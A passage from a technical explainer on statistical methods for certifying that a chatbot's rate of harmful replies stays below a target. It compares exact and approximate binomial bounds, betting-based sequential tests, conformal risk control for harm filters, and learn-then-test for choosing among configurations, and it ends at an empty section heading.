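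The formula is still too lenient when the sample contains a harmful conversation. With K = 1 the bound is about 2.645/n, which reaches the target after about 26,400 conversations, fewer than the exact test requires with no failures. At 29,956 conversations the formula certifies a model with zero or one failure, so a model whose true rate equals the target passes 20% of the time. Even with ten failures, where the approximation should be fairly accurate, the formula requires about 152,000 conversations, and a model at the target passes a test of that size about 11% of the time.

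Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the two-sided version behaves erratically as the sample grows. With a true rate of 0.005, the nominal 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time at n = 591 but only 79.2% at n = 592. Coverage drops because the interval for a sample with exactly one event barely includes 0.005 at n = 591 and barely misses it at n = 592. Coverage then recovers slowly until n = 954, where it drops sharply again because the interval for two events starts to miss 0.005. For a true rate of 0.0001, the first sharp drop comes at about 29,600 conversations, very close to the size of the zero-failure test.

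Textbooks warn against using the interval when the expected number of events is small. Brown and colleagues collected such warnings from 11 popular textbooks and found them inadequate. Even when np(1 − p) is at least 10, which at the target rate requires 100,000 conversations, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be as low as 92.6% in large samples.

### Is the exact bound too cautious?

The same paper is the best-known criticism of Clopper-Pearson. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice for practical use. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often much more, so it is wider than necessary. They prefer intervals whose coverage stays close to 95% on average, even if it sometimes falls below. In a comment printed with the paper, Agresti and Coull also find Clopper-Pearson too conservative, though they agree that an exact method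 might seem the gold standard. They suggest a "mid-P" correction, which includes only half the probability of the observed count when calculating how surprising that count is.

The bound is cautious because the number of harmful replies is a whole number, so the bound can take only n + 1 values. Scholz illustrates this with samples of 100, where the lowest possible 95% upper bound is 0.0295. If the true rate is 0.029, the bound is therefore never too low. In 1,000 simulated samples, it was too low 3.8% of the time when the true rate was 0.030, and only 0.9% of the time when the rate was 0.043. The probability that the bound is too low reaches 5% only when the true rate equals one of the bound's possible values.

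For most surveys and experiments, the critics of exact intervals are probably right. If someone wants to know what share of voters prefer a candidate, a shorter interval is worth an occasional dip to 93% coverage. But Brown and colleagues make an exception for anyone who insists that coverage never fall below the stated level, and a safety certificate needs that guarantee. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) names it as the obvious benefit of exact intervals, and notes that practitioners still use them widely despite the criticism. Scholz, who writes about accidents and defects, objects to using average coverage as a standard for bounding risks, because a good average can hide poor coverage in particular cases.

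The choice of method makes a large difference at the low rates that matter here. The next table applies the one-sided 95% version of each method to a clean sample. The last column gives the chance that a model exactly at the target passes, which must be at most 5% for the certificate to be valid.

| Method | Clean conversations needed | Model at the target passes |
|---|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull | 32,700 | 3.8% |
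| Clopper-Pearson | 29,956 | 5% |
| Wilson | 27,100 | 6.7% |
| Mid-P | 23,000 | 10% |
| Jeffreys prior | 19,200 | 15% |
| Normal approximation | 1 | almost always |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones, mainly because it is simple. Near zero, the Agresti–Coull interval is more conservative than the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they reject. They also found that the coverage of the Jeffreys interval drops sharply near zero, so they offer a modified version that uses the Clopper-Pearson upper limit when a sample has no events.

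There is another reason the criticism that Clopper-Pearson bounds are wasteful mostly does not apply to a certificate. If a developer fixes n and passes the model when the number of harmful replies, K, is at most k, the error probability for a model at the target is exactly P(K ≤ k). The sample sizes in the earlier table bring this probability close to 5%, so no method could allow one more failure at the same n without exceeding 5%. The bound is wasteful when the developer picks a size between two rows. A sample of 40,000, for example, still allows no failures, so the error probability drops to 1.8%, which is lower than required, and good models are more likely to fail. Brown and colleagues mention better exact methods, but those shorten two-sided intervals by moving error from one end to the other, which is impossible with a one-sided bound.

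### The cost of extending a failed test

A developer who finds one harmful conversation in 29,956 may see in the table that one failure is acceptable in 47,400 and decide to judge another 17,500 conversations. If those are clean, the final count meets the requirement for one failure. Each test alone has an error probability of 5%, but the combined procedure has a higher one.

For a model at the target, the chance of a clean first batch is 5%. The chance of exactly one failure in the first batch is 15.0%, and the chance that the next 17,500 are all clean is 17.4%. Multiplying these gives another 2.6%, so the procedure passes the model with probability

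0.05 + 0.150 × 0.174 ≈ 0.076.

The error probability is about 7.6%. It rises to 9.4% if the developer is also willing to continue to 63,000 conversations, allowing two failures, and to 10.8% with a fourth stage at 77,500, allowing three. Someone who recomputed the 95% bound after every conversation and could continue indefinitely would certify a model exactly at the target with probability 1, because random fluctuations would eventually make the failure count low enough for the number of conversations.

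The developer can avoid this by planning both stages in advance and dividing the 5% between them. With 2.5% for each, the model passes if the first 36,900 conversations are clean, or if at most one of the first 55,700 is harmful. The chance of wrongly passing a model at the target is 3.9%. It is below 5% because some samples pass at both stages, and adding the two error probabilities counts those twice. This works well for two or three planned looks at the data, but each extra look makes the passing requirement stricter at every look.

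### A betting test that can stop at any time

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use a different construction, which allows a developer to check the result after every conversation. The developer plays an imaginary betting game, starting with one unit of money. Before each label arrives, the developer stakes some of it on the conversation being harmless, at odds that would be fair if the harmful-reply rate were exactly α. Each conversation multiplies the developer's wealth by

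1 + κ(α − Y),

where Y is the conversation's label (1 if harmful) and κ sets the size of the bet. The developer certifies the model as soon as wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20.

If the true rate is p, the expected multiplier is 1 + κ(α − p). For a model at the target, this equals 1 and the game is fair. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) gives the same calculation for the fair case. For a model above the target, the expected multiplier is below 1 and the developer loses money on average. A player who starts either game with one unit, and quits on reaching 20, cannot expect to finish with more than one unit. A chance above 5% of reaching 20 units would break this limit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, a result called Ville's inequality. The bound holds however long the game lasts, so the developer can stop or continue at any point for any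 reason.

With κ = 0.5, a harmless conversation multiplies wealth by 1.00005. If no conversations are harmful, wealth reaches 20 after about 59,900 of them (ln 20 / ln 1.00005). A harmful conversation cuts wealth roughly in half, and the developer needs about 13,900 more harmless ones to recover. One failure therefore brings the total to about 73,800, and two bring it to about 87,600. The developer doesn't need to decide in advance how many failures to allow.

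The price for a clean sample is twice that of the zero-failure test, and a larger bet reduces it. But larger bets also make each failure more expensive, and a model has to be further below the target for wealth to grow in the long run:

| Bet size κ | Clean conversations needed | Extra after each failure | Wealth tends to grow if the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 119,800 | 11,500 | 87% of target |
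| 0.5 | 59,900 | 13,900 | 72% of target |
| 0.8 | 37,400 | 20,100 | 50% of target |
| 0.9 | 33,300 | 25,600 | 39% of target |

The largest bet that cannot leave the developer in debt is κ = 1/(1 − α), just over 1. With this bet, each clean conversation multiplies the developer's wealth by 1/(1 − α), so wealth reaches 20 after 29,956 clean conversations. A single harmful conversation reduces it to zero. The zero-failure test is therefore a special case of the betting test, in which the developer stakes everything on each conversation.

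The betting test can need fewer conversations than the fixed plan. For the model in the worked plan, whose rate of harmful replies is a fifth of the target, wealth under a constant bet of κ = 0.8 reaches 20 after about 62,700 conversations on average. The fixed plan always needs 77,500 to issue a certificate, and still fails this model 7% of the time. With no limit on its length, the betting test would eventually pass the model with probability 1. But some runs are much longer than average, so a developer who can run only a fixed number of conversations will sometimes reach that limit before wealth reaches 20.

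A developer who is unsure how large a bet to make can divide the starting money among several bets. If half goes on the largest possible bet and half on κ = 0.5, a sample with no failures needs about 35,300 conversations. With one failure, the first half is lost and the test needs about 87,600 conversations in total. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) extends this to a mixture over all constant bets, and shows that for yes-or-no data the computation per observation doesn't grow with the sample. The developer may also change the bet during the test, as long as each bet depends only on earlier labels.

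*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies the same kind of bet to language models already in use. In its example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers its model releases to fail an automatic check. The hospital monitors this limit continuously and retrains the model every week. A test with a fixed sample size suits this poorly because a cluster of failures in the first thousand answers would already break the contract. The method runs a separate betting game for each confidence threshold, counts only the answers that the threshold would release, and uses the most permissive threshold whose game has been won. It caps the bet at half the maximum, which would be almost exactly κ = 0.5 with a target of 0.0001.

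However, retraining the model during a game weakens what a win establishes. The 5% limit applies only to systems whose rate of harmful replies stays at or above the target throughout the game. If most of the wealth builds up while a good model is deployed, and a worse version replaces it just before wealth reaches 20, the developer would certify the worse version using evidence mostly from the better one. Khosravi and Huo deal with this by assuming limits on how fast the risk can change and by starting new games at set points. A developer who starts a new game whenever the model changes can certify a single version without that assumption.

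If a tester abandons a losing game and starts another with the same model, the guarantee no longer holds, because the tester is effectively retesting until the model passes. The tester can stop at any point and keep the guarantee only if they count every conversation, from the first, in a single game.

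## Conformal risk control: a limit on the average harmful rate

The tests described so far measure a fixed system. If the system fails, the developer changes it and repeats the test with new conversations. Many services run a filter, a second program that gives each reply a harm score and blocks it if the score is too high. The developer can use a labelled sample to set the cut-off so that harmful replies reach users in at most one conversation in 10,000.

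Conformal risk control is a method for making that choice. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues derived it from conformal prediction in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) and tested it on images and question answering. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, replaces a single predicted answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control limits the average of any loss (a number that measures how bad an outcome is) that has a maximum and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies the method to language models and gives the rate of safety violations as one example of a loss it could limit.

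### A loss that never rises with strictness

Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 1, and a filter with strictness λ blocks every reply scoring at least 1 − λ. When the filter blocks a reply, the service ends the conversation. The loss L(λ) is 1 if a harmful reply reaches the user at strictness λ, and 0 otherwise.

The developer collects a calibration sample by running n test conversations with the filter switched off, recording the scores, and having the judge label the replies. The developer can then compute L(λ) at every strictness from these records. A stricter filter can only end a conversation earlier, so it stops all the harm a laxer filter would stop. Each harmful conversation therefore has one critical strictness, the lowest at which the filter ends it before the first harmful reply arrives. If the highest score up to and including that reply is 0.7, the critical strictness is 0.3.

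The argument fails if the service replaces a blocked reply with a refusal and lets the conversation continue. A user whose harmless question was refused might rephrase it, and the model might then write a harmful reply that scores low enough to pass the filter. A laxer filter would have let the first reply through and avoided the harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly in such cases, by constructing losses whose average comes as close as we like to the maximum. They fix this by counting, at each strictness, the conversation's largest loss at that strictness or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but makes the filter much too strict, unless the original loss rarely rises as the filter gets stricter. The developer would also have to rerun the conversations at each strictness, because they can no longer tell from the records what would have happened.

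### Choosing the strictness

Let K(λ) be the number of calibration conversations in which harm gets past the filter at strictness λ, so that the observed loss is K(λ)/n. The developer picks the least strict λ for which

(n × observed loss + 1) / (n + 1) = (K(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next conversation, the first after calibration, as harmful and unblocked. Since K(λ) is at least zero, the left side is at least 1/(n + 1). A target of 0.0001 therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration conversations, and with exactly that many, the filter must stop every harmful one. The filter can miss one when n reaches 19,999, and two when n reaches 29,999.

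The added 1 matters with samples this small. Without it, a developer with 10,000 conversations could accept a filter that lets one harmful conversation through, because the observed loss would be exactly the target of 0.0001. The average true rate for filters chosen this way can be as high as 2/10,001, almost twice the target.

The same rule works with graded labels, such as the earlier 0.2 for an insult and 1 for a recipe for poison. The sum of the grades replaces K(λ), and the minimum is still 9,999 conversations because the worst possible loss is still 1. With 19,999, the filter could let through five insults or one recipe.

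### Why the average stays below the target

Write λ̂ for the strictness the rule selects, and L_{n+1} for the loss of the next conversation. The guarantee is

E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α,

where the expectation E averages over the calibration sample and the next conversation together. The proof assumes that these n + 1 conversations are exchangeable, so that every order of them is equally likely.

Let λ* be the least strict setting at which harm gets through in at most a share α of all n + 1 conversations, including the next one. The developer can't compute λ* without seeing the next conversation, but λ* is never stricter than λ̂. At λ̂, harm gets through in at most K(λ̂) + 1 of the n + 1 conversations, because the next one adds at most one to the count. The rule for choosing λ̂ keeps (K(λ̂) + 1)/(n + 1) at or below α, so λ̂ meets the condition that defines λ*, and λ* is the least strict setting that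 does.

Because the loss never rises with strictness, the next conversation's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ*. We therefore only need to show that the average loss at λ* is at most α.

The value of λ* depends on which n + 1 conversations occurred, but not on their order. Given the set, each conversation is equally likely to be the last, so the expected loss of the last one at λ* is the average loss over the whole set. By the definition of λ*, this average is at most α. This bound holds for every set, so it also holds on average over all sets, which completes the proof.

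With 9,999 calibration conversations, the proof is short. Among these and the next conversation, 10,000 in all, one harmful conversation has the highest critical strictness. If it is in the calibration sample, the developer has set the filter strictly enough to stop it, so the filter will also stop the next conversation if that one is harmful. Harm gets through only if the hardest conversation to stop comes last, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

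The proof makes no assumption about how accurate the harm scores are or how common harm is, but it does require the developer to keep the calibration sample apart from the data used to build the scorer. A scorer trained on the calibration conversations would probably detect harm in them more easily than in the next conversation, so the n + 1 conversations would no longer be exchangeable. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the argument into two parts. First, a loss that never rises makes the selected setting stable when one conversation is added or removed. Second, this stability limits the average loss. The second part can therefore be used for other kinds of loss if stability is established another way.

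### Why a third of the conversations are enough

The zero-failure test needs 29,956 conversations, about three times as many as conformal risk control, because it limits how often a system with a harmful rate above the target passes. Conformal risk control limits only the average harmful rate over all the filters that different calibration samples would produce.

Suppose that the scores are continuous, so that no two conversations tie, and that the harmful-reply rate without the filter is well above the target. If the rule lets k harmful conversations pass, the true rate of the resulting filter varies from one calibration sample to another according to the distribution

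Beta(k + 1, n − k).

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that such a beta distribution is exact when no scores are tied. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives its parameters from the size of the calibration set and the rank of the score used as the cut-off. Here, conversations that are harmless at every level of strictness have tied scores, but these ties don't affect the result as long as the rates in question are below the unfiltered rate.

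The Clopper-Pearson bound is the 95th percentile of this distribution. Conformal risk control uses the mean, (k + 1)/(n + 1). When k = 0, the mean is about 1/n and the 95th percentile is about 3/n, which explains the factor of three.

An average of 0.0001 leaves plenty of room for individual filters to exceed it. Let λ₀ be the strictness at which the true rate is exactly 0.0001. By definition, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and still gets through at λ₀. If the calibration sample contains at least one such conversation, the developer has to set the filter stricter than λ₀, which brings the true rate below the target. If it contains none, the developer stops at a laxer setting and the true rate is above the target. The chance that 9,999 conversations contain none is

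0.9999^9,999 ≈ 0.37.

In 37% of calibration samples, the resulting filter has a true harmful rate above the target. The rate is more than twice the target in 14% of samples and more than three times the target in 5%. In the other 63% of samples, the rate is below the target, which brings the average over all samples down to 0.0001.

A larger calibration sample makes the excess smaller, but it doesn't make it less common:

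| Calibration conversations | Harmful ones that may pass | Chance that the true rate is above 0.0001 | 95% of filters have a true rate below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 0 | 37% | 0.00030 |
| 19,999 | 1 | 41% | 0.00024 |
| 29,999 | 2 | 42% | 0.00021 |
| 99,999 | 9 | 46% | 0.00016 |
| 999,999 | 99 | 49% | 0.00012 |

With a million conversations, nearly half the filters still exceed the target, though few exceed it by more than a fifth. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution, and that the tail determines how often a calibration sample is unlucky.

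This problem is hard to see in experiments at looser targets because their samples contain many failures. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of 0.1 for the share of tumour pixels that a program misses in medical images, and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits, the miss rate averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114, about a ninth of the target. For a filter calibrated on 9,999 conversations at a target of 0.0001, the standard deviation of the true rate is as large as the target. A calibration set of 1,000 points is too small for certifying rare harm, although *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that this size is enough for most purposes.

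Tied scores make the 37% an upper limit instead of an exact figure. Ties are common when a language model does the scoring. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) had a model rate its confidence in factual claims from 0 to 1, and found that the ratings clustered on a few values. They added random noise of up to 0.01 to each rating so that they could calibrate to any target. Adding such noise to harm scores gives a developer a finer choice of settings, but also brings the chance of exceeding the target back towards 37%.

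### When an average guarantee is enough

An average guarantee suits someone who will calibrate many filters and cares about the total harm. Suppose a company supplies chatbots to 1,000 clients, calibrates a separate filter for each on 9,999 conversations, and then handles 100,000 conversations per client. The expected total is at most 10,000 harmful conversations. If the calibration samples are independent, the lax and strict filters largely cancel out, and the actual total will very probably be within about 7% of its expected value. An insurer that paid a fixed sum for each harmful conversation could use the 10,000 figure to set a premium.

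About 370 of the clients have a filter whose true rate is above the target, and about 50 of those have a rate more than three times the target. No client can tell from the calibration results whether their filter exceeds the target, because every filter stopped all the harmful conversations in its own sample.

A developer with a single chatbot is in the same position as one of those clients. The filter stays the same after calibration, so an unlucky sample affects every later conversation. On a service with a million conversations a day, there is a 5% chance that the filter lets through 300 or more harmful ones a day, instead of the expected 100, for as long as it stays in use. If the developer claimed publicly that this filter's rate is at most 0.0001, there would be a 37% chance that the claim was false, whereas the certificate allows 5%.

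Testing the filter on new conversations would often reveal the difference. The developer could run a zero-failure test with 29,956 new conversations. The filter would pass only if the 9,999 conversations used for calibration included the harmful conversation that is hardest to stop out of all 39,955. The chance of this is about 25%, so about three in four of these filters would not earn the certificate.

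The guarantee also fails if the developer repeats the calibration and keeps the most convenient result. With ten calibration samples of 9,999 each, using the laxest of the ten filters raises the average true harmful rate to about 0.00029. Each filter satisfies the rule, but the guarantee applies only to a filter chosen before comparing it with others.

The developer can get a high-probability guarantee from the same beta distribution by drawing a larger sample. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) calculates the calibration size this way for a chosen confidence level. For a 95% chance that the filter's true rate is at most 0.0001, with no harmful conversation allowed to pass, the developer again needs a calibration sample of 29,956. Learn then test, covered in the next section, gives this kind of guarantee for systems with many settings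 and doesn't require that the loss never rise.

### Blocking everything always qualifies

With only 5,000 calibration conversations, no setting satisfies the rule, because even a filter that stops all the harm gives 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, which is above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues specify that the developer then uses the strictest setting available. The proof still holds if the loss at that setting is at most α. For a harm filter, the loss is zero because the strictest setting blocks every reply.

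The guarantee therefore holds for any sample size and any scorer, however poor, but it doesn't ensure that the chatbot ever answers. Emmenegger and colleagues' system for limiting factual errors can also decline to answer, which always counts as making no false claim. It draws new answers from the high-scoring part of the model's distribution instead of deleting claims from a finished answer, and this requires more calibration data. They reserve a small probability β for declining, and in the idealised version of their rule the added 1 becomes 1/β. With β = 0.1 and a target of 0.0001, the minimum sample would grow from 9,999 to 99,999.

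For a less extreme case, suppose that one unfiltered conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the harm scores are unrelated to harm. Calibration on 9,999 conversations would include about ten harmful ones with randomly scattered scores, so a filter strict enough to stop all ten would stop about 90% of all conversations. Harm would then get through in one conversation in 10,000 on average, as guaranteed. But among the conversations that the filter doesn't stop, one in 1,000 would still be harmful.

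The two rates differ because the loss is averaged over all conversations, including those the filter stops. Users who get complete answers may care more about the rate among completed conversations. A developer who wants to limit that rate has to say so in the certificate. The developer also needs a different procedure, because that rate can rise as the filter gets stricter if the filter stops mostly harmless conversations.

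### The least that a filter must withhold

A filter that recognised harm perfectly would withhold very little. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum for any method that limits the rate among released outputs. Let μ be the harmful rate before filtering and w the share withheld. The released conversations contribute at most α(1 − w) to μ, and the withheld ones contribute at most w, which happens if all of them are harmful. Therefore

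μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w, which means w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

For α = 0.0001, the filter must withhold at least 0.09% of conversations if μ = 0.001 and at least 0.99% if μ = 0.01. If the developer divides by all conversations, as in conformal risk control, the minimum is μ − α, which is almost the same at these rates.

Real filters withhold more than the minimum because they misclassify some harmless conversations as harmful. To reduce a rate of 0.001 to 0.0001, a filter has to stop 90% of the harmful conversations. If it also stops 2% of the harmless ones, it withholds about 2.1% of all conversations, 23 times the minimum. Kotte calls this excess an ordering gap, because it would disappear if the scores ranked every harmful output above every harmless one. If the score carries no information about harm, the gap is as large as possible, and only releasing nothing can limit the rate among released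 outputs.

Good ranking matters even more when the calibration sample is small. With 9,999 conversations and a target of 0.0001, the filter must be strict enough to stop every harmful conversation in the sample. If one of them has a very low harm score, the filter will also stop every harmless conversation that scores as high or higher. More calibration data helps because the rule then lets through a few of the harmful conversations with the lowest scores.

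### Kotte's experiments

Kotte tested when such guarantees are achievable in practice, using wrong answers instead of harmful ones. Kotte ran six openly available language models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks were picking out names in text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions, and extracting data into a fixed format. Up to six scores measured how reliable each output was, and the system withheld outputs that scored below a threshold. With targets of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, this gave 716 configurations of model, dataset, score and target.

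The preprint's procedure tests thresholds from the strictest downwards and stops at the first failure. The chance of certifying a threshold whose error rate among released outputs is above the target is therefore at most 10%. Despite the preprint's title, this is not the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues. The procedure certified 51 of the 716 configurations with Hoeffding bounds, 72 with empirical Bernstein bounds, and 80 with a betting test. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the held-out test data.

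Most configurations failed because the models made too many errors. Average error ranged from about 3% on data extraction to 80% on one set of questions. The 72-billion-parameter model had an error of 24% on names in news articles, so any valid method would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% target. The scores were also weak. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the best general-purpose score reached 0.82 on one question set, and several others stayed near 0.5 on most datasets.

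Three simpler threshold rules, chosen on the calibration data without a guarantee, exceeded the 0.10 target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings and withheld about 85% of outputs. The certified configurations withheld only 7.5% on average, but this comparison favors them because it excludes the hard configurations, which the procedure could not certify.

These results only partly apply to rare harm. The strictest target was 0.05, which is 500 times looser than 0.0001. The largest dataset had 3,610 examples, with 60% of them used for calibration, so conformal risk control at a target of 0.0001 would have withheld everything on all eight datasets. For a chatbot that is harmful once in 1,000 conversations, the minimum share to withhold is tiny, so the likely obstacles are too few calibration conversations and a scorer that misses unusual harm.

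Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, moving from news articles to social media, from news articles to Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to questions typed into Google. At a target of 0.10, the error rate among released outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the system withheld nearly everything. One model with a threshold set on trivia questions was wrong in 56% of the answers it released to Google questions. Error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84% before filtering, so these runs don't separate the effect of the changed data from the models' poor performance on the new task. An average guarantee can also break under much smaller changes. If the probability of some kind of harmful conversation rises by 0.0001 after calibration, and the filter misses that kind, the average rate can double.

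Adjusting the threshold during use did not solve the problem. Kotte tried adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each output according to whether a released answer was wrong. Each of the seven step sizes tested exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs. The adjustment steers the share of all outputs that are both wrong and released, so the error rate among released outputs can stay far above the target when the system withholds many outputs.

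A monitor that also received labels showing whether each withheld output was wrong stayed within the target in all 16 runs, because it released outputs only at thresholds it had already certified. On data where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. But its margin of error is wider than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, so at a target of 0.0001 and 95% confidence, it too would need labels for more than 150 million outputs before it could release any.

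## Learn then test: choosing among many configurations

Developers usually have more than one candidate to test. They may have 20 wordings of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), several filters with many strictness settings each, and more than one version of the model. Each complete combination is a configuration. If developers test all the configurations and launch the best one that passes, a bound meant for a single system no longer holds for the one they launch.

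Testing many configurations creates the same problem as retesting one system until it passes. If 20 system prompts all have harmful-reply rates just above 0.0001, and each takes its own zero-failure test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With 100 prompts it is 99.4%. The developer would then publish a 95% certificate for a prompt that passed by chance.

Testing every candidate on the same conversations sometimes lowers the chance of a false certificate. If 20 filters let the same harmful conversations through, they pass or fail together, and the chance stays near 5%. If each filter lets different ones through, the chance is again about 64%. Nobody knows the overlap in advance, so a sound procedure has to work for any overlap.

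### One hypothesis per configuration

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of configuration as running many statistical tests at once. For a harmful-reply rate, the method works as follows.

1. Before seeing any labels, the developer lists N configurations. Each has its own null hypothesis, which is that its rate exceeds α. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the configuration.
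2. For configuration j, the developer counts the harmful conversations K_j and computes a p-value, the chance that a system exactly at the target would give a count this low: p_j = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ K_j).
3. A multiple-testing correction sets how small a p-value must be, so that the chance of certifying even one bad configuration is at most δ.
4. The developer launches any configuration that passed.

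With a single configuration, certifying when p_j ≤ δ is the same as checking that the Clopper-Pearson bound is at most α. With many configurations, the method adds a correction that covers all the passing ones together, so the developer can use the same conversations to choose freely among them, for instance by taking the one that blocks the fewest harmless replies. If no configuration passes, the method doesn't certify any of them.

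The developer can also limit two rates at once. Suppose the filter may let harm through in at most one conversation in 10,000 and may block at most 2% of harmless conversations. For each configuration, the developer computes a p-value for each limit and uses the larger of the two. This needs no further correction, because a configuration that breaks a limit can pass only if its p-value for that limit is misleadingly small.

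### What a longer list costs

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the error probability equally and certifies configuration j only if p_j ≤ δ/N. With 20 configurations, each test has an error probability of 0.25%, and the total cannot exceed 5% even if the errors never coincide. When no harmful conversation gets through, the condition becomes

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ/N, which means n ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − α).

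The table gives the number of conversations for each configuration at α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05. The last column is the chance that a given configuration passes the zero-failure test if its true rate is a tenth of the target.

| Configurations | Conversations, no failure allowed | Conversations, one failure allowed | Good configuration passes with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 | 47,400 | 74% |
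| 20 | 59,900 | 82,100 | 55% |
| 100 | 76,000 | 100,000 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 125,100 | 37% |

Making the list of configurations ten times longer adds only about 23,000 conversations to the number required. One experiment in *Learn then Test* searches a grid of about a million pairs of settings, and a list that long would require only about 168,000 conversations here.

The correction weakens the guarantee more when the sample is small and the bound is loose. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) removes false claims from a model's descriptions of images by setting a threshold on a confidence score. It calibrates on 400 prompts and considers up to 20,000 thresholds, using Hoeffding's inequality. For a single threshold, the test would limit the average share of false claims among those kept to 10%, with 90% confidence. Correcting for 20,000 thresholds raises that limit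 to 17.0%. The thresholds are also the scores in the calibration sample, whereas the theorem behind learn then test assumes a list fixed beforehand. A grid of 100 thresholds chosen in advance would satisfy that assumption and lower the limit to 13.9%.

The Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary. Neighbouring settings of one filter let nearly the same conversations through, so testing 1,000 of them creates far fewer than 1,000 separate chances of error. Other corrections use this overlap to be less strict.

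### Testing in a fixed order

A developer who can guess which configurations are safest may need no correction. The developer ranks them by expected safety before seeing the labels, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Every configuration that passed is certified.

This works because the procedure can certify a bad configuration only if it reaches the first bad one in the order and passes it, which has a chance of at most 5%. Later bad configurations don't add to the risk, because the procedure reaches them only after wrongly passing the first.

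For a filter, the natural order runs from the strictest setting to the laxest. The strictest blocks every reply, so it always passes if the sample has at least 29,956 conversations. With exactly that many, the developer can try any number of settings, loosening the filter until the first harmful conversation gets through and then returning to the previous setting.

System prompts have no such order. Suppose that 20 of them have a harmful-reply rate one-tenth of the target. The first fails its test 26% of the time, and the developer then certifies nothing, though 19 good prompts remain. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and divide the error probability among them. With five starting points, each gets an error probability of 1%, so each test requires 46,050 conversations with no harmful reply. A failure in one run doesn't stop the other four.

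"Learn then Test" also describes a more flexible scheme. When a configuration passes, its share of the error probability is reassigned to others. Suppose a developer tests two filters on 50,000 conversations and allots each an error probability of 2.5%. Filter A lets no harmful conversations through and has a p-value of 0.7%, so it passes. Filter B lets one through and has a p-value of 4.0%, which is above its 2.5% threshold. But adding A's 2.5% raises B's threshold to 5%, so B passes too. In the experiment with a million settings, this scheme broke its limits in about 10% of runs when δ was 10%, so it used all the error probability it was allowed.

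### When a stricter setting can be worse

Learn then test grew out of a method for losses that never rise with strictness. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) choose the laxest setting for which the upper confidence bound is below α at that setting and every stricter one. Assume for simplicity that the true rate changes smoothly, so that there is a laxest setting at which it equals α. Any setting with a higher rate is laxer still, so the method can choose it only if the bound at the setting where the rate equals α is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. A bound valid for one setting at a time is therefore enough, even though the developer uses the data to choose among all the settings.

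If the rate of harmful replies can rise again as the filter gets stricter, bad settings may lie anywhere in the range, and each could be certified by mistake. Learn then test accounts for all of these possible errors, so it doesn't need the rate to move in one direction. It can therefore handle a service that replaces a blocked reply with a refusal and lets the conversation continue, as long as the developer runs the conversations under each setting.

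Learn then test can also limit the harmful rate among completed conversations, which conformal risk control could not do directly. The developer counts only the conversations that the filter didn't stop. If a setting stops 10% of them, the developer needs about 33,300 conversations to get 29,956 completed ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues do the same for an image classifier that may give no answer, computing its error rate only on the images it classified.

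Testing in a fixed order remains valid for these rates. As Kotte notes, whether the rate changes steadily affects only interpretation and the chance of finding a good setting. If the rate rose temporarily, the scan would end early and miss acceptable settings beyond the rise. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set a single threshold that limits invented statements, and learn then test in a fixed order to search a two-dimensional grid for settings that limit omissions.

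### Two guarantees under one name

Several papers from 2026 use the name conformal risk control for procedures that give this kind of high-probability guarantee. Atabuzzaman and colleagues call theirs a conformal risk control framework and base it on learn then test. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduces conformal risk control as a limit on an expected value, then uses learn then test to get a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Kotte also uses the name this way in the paper's title.

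*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the two. It describes high-probability control as the stronger guarantee, which typically needs a larger calibration sample, and recommends it when a single safety violation would have serious consequences. A reader who sees the name should check whether the guarantee includes a δ.

### One set of labels or many

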